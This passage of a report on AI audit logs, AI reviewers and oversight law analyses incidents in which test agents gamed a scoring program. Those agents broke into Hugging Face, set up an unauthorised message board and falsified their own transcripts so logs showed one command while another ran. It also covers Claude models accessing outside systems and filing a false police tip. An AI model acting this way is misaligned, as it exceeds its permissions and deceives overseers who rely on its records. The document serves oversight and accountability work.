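where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 20%, both miss 4% of errors if their misses are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1 they both miss 20%, and the reviewer adds nothing.

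*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on identifying the first mistake in failed coding runs. In one set of 22 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer 16 times, and none of those answers matched the study's reference step. In two runs, all five models gave the same answer, which differed from the reference. The reference step may not be quite the same thing as the first mistake, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models share errors. But it suggests that a second opinion from the same developer's models is far from independent.

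The usual reply is to choose a reviewer from another developer. Queen and colleagues did this in their test with planted errors, where Claude models did most of the research and GPT models audited it. The GPT models' high scores therefore don't show how well a model would audit its own family's work. Using different developers should help, but both models can still learn a misconception that is common in their training data.

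AI reviewers may also share priorities that differ from people's. *PROBE* (2026) reports that coding agents find different bugs from the ones a project's maintainers fix, even though most of the bugs they find are real. A panel confirmed 85–94% of sampled findings from four OpenAI models.

Ordinary programs complement AI reviewers because they fail in different ways. A script that compares two lists of image hashes will find the 1,100 exact duplicates regardless of any model's assessment of the classifier. Companies should use such scripts for questions that can be answered mechanically, and use AI reviewers for questions that need interpretation.

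### Checking the reviewer

If an AI reviewer reports "I examined every file and found no leak", that claim needs evidence as much as a figure like "91.2%" does. Critics object that every reviewer would then need another reviewer, without end.

Software can check some statements about a review without using another model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents say they covered with transcripts of what they opened. In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Luna opened all 100 files, read every line and flagged all four planted defects, so its description of the audit's scope was accurate. In the two code tasks, Sun and colleagues' software similarly rejects findings that cite lines the monitor never opened.

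These checks establish what the AI reviewer read, but not whether it understood it. The AI examiners in *Hearsay* often misjudged whose words they were relying on. For the findings the reviewer does report, the chain of reviewers checking reviewers can end with a person, provided each finding links to an item short enough to read. Someone who opens the two lists of images can check the finding without auditing the AI's reasoning.

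Faults that the AI reviewer missed are harder to check for, because there is no link to open. A company can estimate how common they are by having people examine a random sample of the reports that the AI reviewer passed. If they find faults in 3 of 100 reports, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 8%, so a useful estimate requires people to read a fair number of reports.

### People working with an AI reviewer

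Queen and colleagues also tested people working with audit agents. They had AI write a research paper about an earlier DiscoveryAgent run, then inserted 36 errors that were neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find. Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper, the code, the stored checkpoints and an audit agent. The other four had only the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools.

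| | With the audit agent | Paper and code only |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 14 of 33 | 1 of 21 |

The first group found 14 inserted errors and the other group found one. The advantage is large enough to take seriously, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only four people. Even with the audit agent, the average participant found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in an hour.

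The comparison also changed two things at once, because one group had both the AI and the full record, while the other had neither. Reviewers might have done almost as well with an AI that could read only the paper and the code. To find out what the trail added, the researchers would need one group with that AI but no checkpoints and another with the checkpoints but no AI.

The study doesn't show how readily people defer to an AI reviewer. Of the 33 problems participants reported with its help, 19 matched no inserted error. Some may have been genuine faults in an AI-written paper, and others may have been false alarms that participants accepted from the audit agent. The researchers didn't determine which were which, so nobody can calculate the participants' sensitivity or criterion.

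At least one participant did challenge a finding. The audit agent had flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it. The agent recognised that two different quantities were involved and withdrew the finding. The participant could challenge it because they could inspect the evidence. The study didn't test whether audit agents also withdraw correct findings under pressure. If they do, this exchange is less reassuring.

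Advocates reply that deference matters less if the AI reviewer is better than a hurried person. This is a fair argument when the AI checks claims against a well-kept record, where GPT-5.6 Sol made few mistakes, but a weaker one when it chooses which decisions to raise, where the monitors missed many and raised many needlessly. A company can measure deference by extending its planted-error tests to the AI's report. It would add some false findings, remove some true ones, and count how many of each its human reviewers notice.

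## What records have done in investigations, and what the law requires

Unlike the researchers in most of the experiments, investigators don't know where the errors are, and the records they need may be incomplete, unread for months, or held by a company that the findings could harm. In several real cases, people learned a good deal from the records after the event, but the records did little to prevent it, mostly because nobody had acted on them in time.

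### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been given security exercises, many of them impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked mainly from two sets of records:

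- a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each the stored log of one agent's run, including its written reasoning

The records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts also suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described them as trying to steal solutions.

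By comparing the two records, the investigators could estimate how complete each one was, which they could not have done with the transcripts alone. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

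On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the board but did nothing worse. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

Agents had falsified some of the transcripts. Many agents aimed to alter their own records because they expected a grader to read them, although OpenAI's setup had no such grader. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. However, their automated search had missed some cases that they found by other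 means, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Sealing wouldn't have exposed these entries, because they were already false when they were written. The visible steps the agents had to take to set up the trick helped expose them. So did the agents' written reasoning, which often revealed what they intended and which they made little effort to alter.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they can't exclude it. If the board had been sealed and an outsider had held a checkpoint from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether any earlier message had been changed.

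Simpler gaps in the records also slowed the investigation. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They never learned why a large group of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

### Who read the transcripts, and on whose terms

There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and three people couldn't read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

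The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to look again, it suggested the previous analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the act.

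Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but say the investigation would have been infeasible without AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, raise the same difficulty more generally, saying that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

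OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It agreed on seven questions with METR and limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

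In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that a report can't be independent if the company can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions during drafting, but they stand by their findings. Readers can reasonably trust the report's account of what the agents did, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

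### Transcripts that nobody had read

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic kept the transcript but didn't notice the incident until August.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the delay. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, but the search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January incident, while gathering transcripts for METR. The outside request for records therefore led the company to find a gap in its own search before METR had read anything.

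Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to read them at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring if Claude recognises serious misconduct by other copies of Claude, the assumption that troubled METR's investigators.

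Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are considerably broader than OpenAI's and would let METR check whether the four incidents are part of a wider pattern.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less serious behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. One of these forms went to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police responded that technology companies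 must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic and the website both had a record of the tip, but for more than two months nobody told the police about it. Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's transcript could show what Claude submitted, but only the website's records could show that no detective had wasted time on the tip.

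### What would settle the dispute over a discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viral DNA, laid out like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

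Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched unpublished work there. The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

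Each explanation calls for a different record.

| Possible explanation | Record that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found the pattern in public DNA data | Full transcripts, with the versions of the databases they searched | Why they looked where they did |
| Scientists steered the search | Every instruction to the agents, including those for abandoned searches | Anything that people discussed elsewhere |
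| Claude learned of the work in training | A search of the training data for the Copenhagen team's text | Whether any match affected the result |
| Staff read the team's conversations | An access log for users' conversations, from a system the biologists don't control | Copies that someone had already made |
| The agents read about it online | A gateway's record of the pages they opened | What the model already knew |

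The agents' own transcripts would address only some of these. A model brings what it learned in training to every run, and the transcript doesn't record when it draws on that knowledge. Even if researchers found the Copenhagen text in the training data, they would have to train a model without it and repeat the search to see whether the text affected the result.

The records would also make it easier to refute Anthropic's statement that there was "only high-level direction" than to prove it. One detailed instruction to look at these enzymes would contradict the statement, while supporting it would require Anthropic to show that the record of instructions was complete. Dated notebooks in Copenhagen could prove that the team was first, but not where Claude got the idea.

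### Evidence that METR saw and readers didn't

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

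Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers now have little to check METR's judgement against. The assessment is still some evidence because it disagrees with Anthropic, which controlled the removals, and a company is unlikely to edit a report to make itself look less candid.

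Hashes could reduce the problem slightly. If METR published a salted hash of each withheld document, anyone who later saw the documents could confirm they were the ones METR had used. A second assessor with the same access would help more, since readers mainly need to know whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows how much harm can follow when one side holds the records. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, recorded sales in Post Office branches from 1999. When it showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon.

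Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions, known as audit data. Subpostmasters couldn't consult it themselves. The Post Office could request extracts, but had to pay extra beyond a yearly limit set in its contract. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and in many of the cases prosecutors had never obtained the audit data.

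Even if perfectly preserved, the audit data would not always have shown who made a transaction. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), a civil case brought by more than 500 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions, and that in the older version of Horizon these could look as though the subpostmaster had made them.

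Much of the evidence about faults came from Fujitsu's internal records, including a list of known errors that the Post Office had resisted disclosing. Similarly, a customer investigating an AI agent may need both the agent's log and the harness's fault history. For example, someone who knew that SWE-agent drops certain tool calls would read its logs differently.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament removed that rule on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves, because they needed evidence of a fault to challenge the record, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the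 presumption.

A court that applied the same presumption to a sealed agent log could repeat the mistake, since a seal doesn't show that the harness wrote the log correctly.

### Hospital access logs

Hospitals have dealt for decades with logs that are too long to read. Their systems record who opens each patient's file, partly to catch staff who look up neighbours, colleagues or celebrities.

Røstad and Edsberg studied an access log from a Norwegian hospital in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff could override the normal access limits if they gave a reason, and the hospital was supposed to audit these overrides. But staff used the override so often, and gave such uninformative reasons, that Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse.

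One remedy is to explain the ordinary entries automatically. Fabbri and LeFevre, in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), matched accesses at the University of Michigan's health system to appointments and other stored information that would justify them. They could explain over 94%. In a hospital with a million accesses a week, that could still leave almost 60,000 to check, which at one minute each would take about 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper, since a nurse who has an appointment with a patient might still open the file out of curiosity.

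Another remedy is to rank accesses by how suspicious they look. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues tested two statistical models on 58 accesses that a hospital had already investigated and found improper (*Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records*, 2011). The models flagged 76% and 79% of them, while a simpler baseline flagged none. Because the hospital had already found all 58, the models may do worse on improper accesses it missed.

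Reading records promptly can change what people do next. In a 2022 trial by Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, software at a large medical centre identified 444 employees who had opened files without authorisation. About half received an email warning that night. Of those 219 people, four (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the other 225 (40%). One of the researchers ran a company that sells this kind of software, but the difference is very large. The warnings went to people who fear for their jobs, so the result supports prompt review of the staff who run AI agents more than warning the agents.

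### Explaining an event and catching it in time

An investigator can spend weeks on a record and still reach the right answer, but to prevent harm, someone has to read the record, recognise the problem and act before the harm occurs. The table shows how much that would have required.

| Event | Delay | What faster reading could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Five days from the main board's first message to Hugging Face cutting off access | Stopped the agents before the attack, which began more than two days after that message |
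| False police tip | 81 days until the police knew | Let the police discard it sooner, but not prevented it |
| Intrusion in January | About seven months until Anthropic noticed | Exposed the mistaken internet connection before some later tests |
| Horizon | Years, and in some cases about two decades | Prevented many of the convictions |

The third row matters because the same testing partner built all four tests that went wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the later incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, a newer model. If someone had read the January transcript promptly, Anthropic might have fixed the connection before testing that model.

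Reading a small random sample can catch widespread misconduct but is of little use against a single bad act. If reviewers read a share f of all transcripts and n of them contain the problem, then

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. A reviewer who read 1% of transcripts at that point would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one from those agents. By the time 700 agents were involved, that chance would have been 99.9%, but the chance of seeing the one transcript containing the false tip would have been 1%.

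This assumes reviewers read the transcripts the same day and recognise what they see. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a 1% sample would have contained hundreds of very long transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning, tool use and other actions.

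An action that can't be undone has to be checked beforehand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check on web forms could have stopped the false tip. But such a classifier detects only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought of, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

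The check also needs reliable information about the action. Some of OpenAI's agents could make the log show a harmless command while a different one ran, so a classifier that read only the log would have approved the action. Agents would have a harder time disguising an action from a gateway that monitors it as it takes effect.

Later investigation is still valuable when a live check works, because someone has to find out what the check missed. A live check works from a few accurate details that must be available immediately. Investigators need a complete record, kept long enough for someone to work out what to ask.

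### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. According to Zhao, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

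Four articles matter most here. The Act calls a company that develops a system its provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer.

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks, notice major changes and monitor how the system works.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
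- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. They must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of the four requires hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second record from an independent writer. Article 15 requires the system to resist attacks, which might lead a company to protect its logs, but it doesn't mention logs. A plain text log that the harness writes and its owner can edit could therefore satisfy Article 12.

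The Act comes closest to requiring proof of review in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The log shows who confirmed the match, but not whether they examined it carefully. For other systems, a deployer can appoint a trained overseer without recording what that person opened. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

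The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic noticed its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence. Subpostmasters also needed records from years earlier.

Under Article 21 of the Act, an authority that gives reasons can demand the logs a provider controls. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but gives them no general right to the log. Someone in a subpostmaster's position would still need an authority or a court to obtain the log.

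Many AI agents fall outside these duties. An agent that writes code or improves a classifier is not high-risk merely because it works alone, and the Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research. The agents in the Hugging Face case were in an internal test, so these logging rules probably would not have applied to them.

### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves technical detail to standards, and the relevant ones are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, went to a vote as a draft in 2025. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting their guidance on logging. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU formally adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

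Two NIST drafts are on related subjects. AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models, leaving whole systems to future work, and AI 200-2 covers evaluation. NIST guidance of this kind is voluntary.

| Rule or draft | Tamper evidence | Independent record | Proof that a reviewer used the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Not required | Not required | Only the names of those who verify biometric matches |
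| AI Act, Article 14 | Not required | Not required | Not required, but two people must normally verify a biometric match |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Not required | Not required | Not required, although deployers must monitor the system |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| prEN 18229-1 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
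| NIST AI 300-1 | Doesn't cover agents' run logs | Doesn't cover them | Doesn't cover them |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Concerns evaluation, not routine logging | Same | Same |

Zhao found that the available drafts didn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. One IETF draft on agents' permissions requires software that follows it to keep tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum list of fields omits details such as an email's recipient, so an auditor could receive an intact log of every email an agent sent without learning who received them.

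Companies can ask for more in their contracts. A customer could require the supplier to keep logs for several years, send checkpoints to an outsider, provide access to a gateway's record after an incident, and disclose known faults in the harness. The customer should agree on these terms before an incident, because the supplier can't recover records that were never made.
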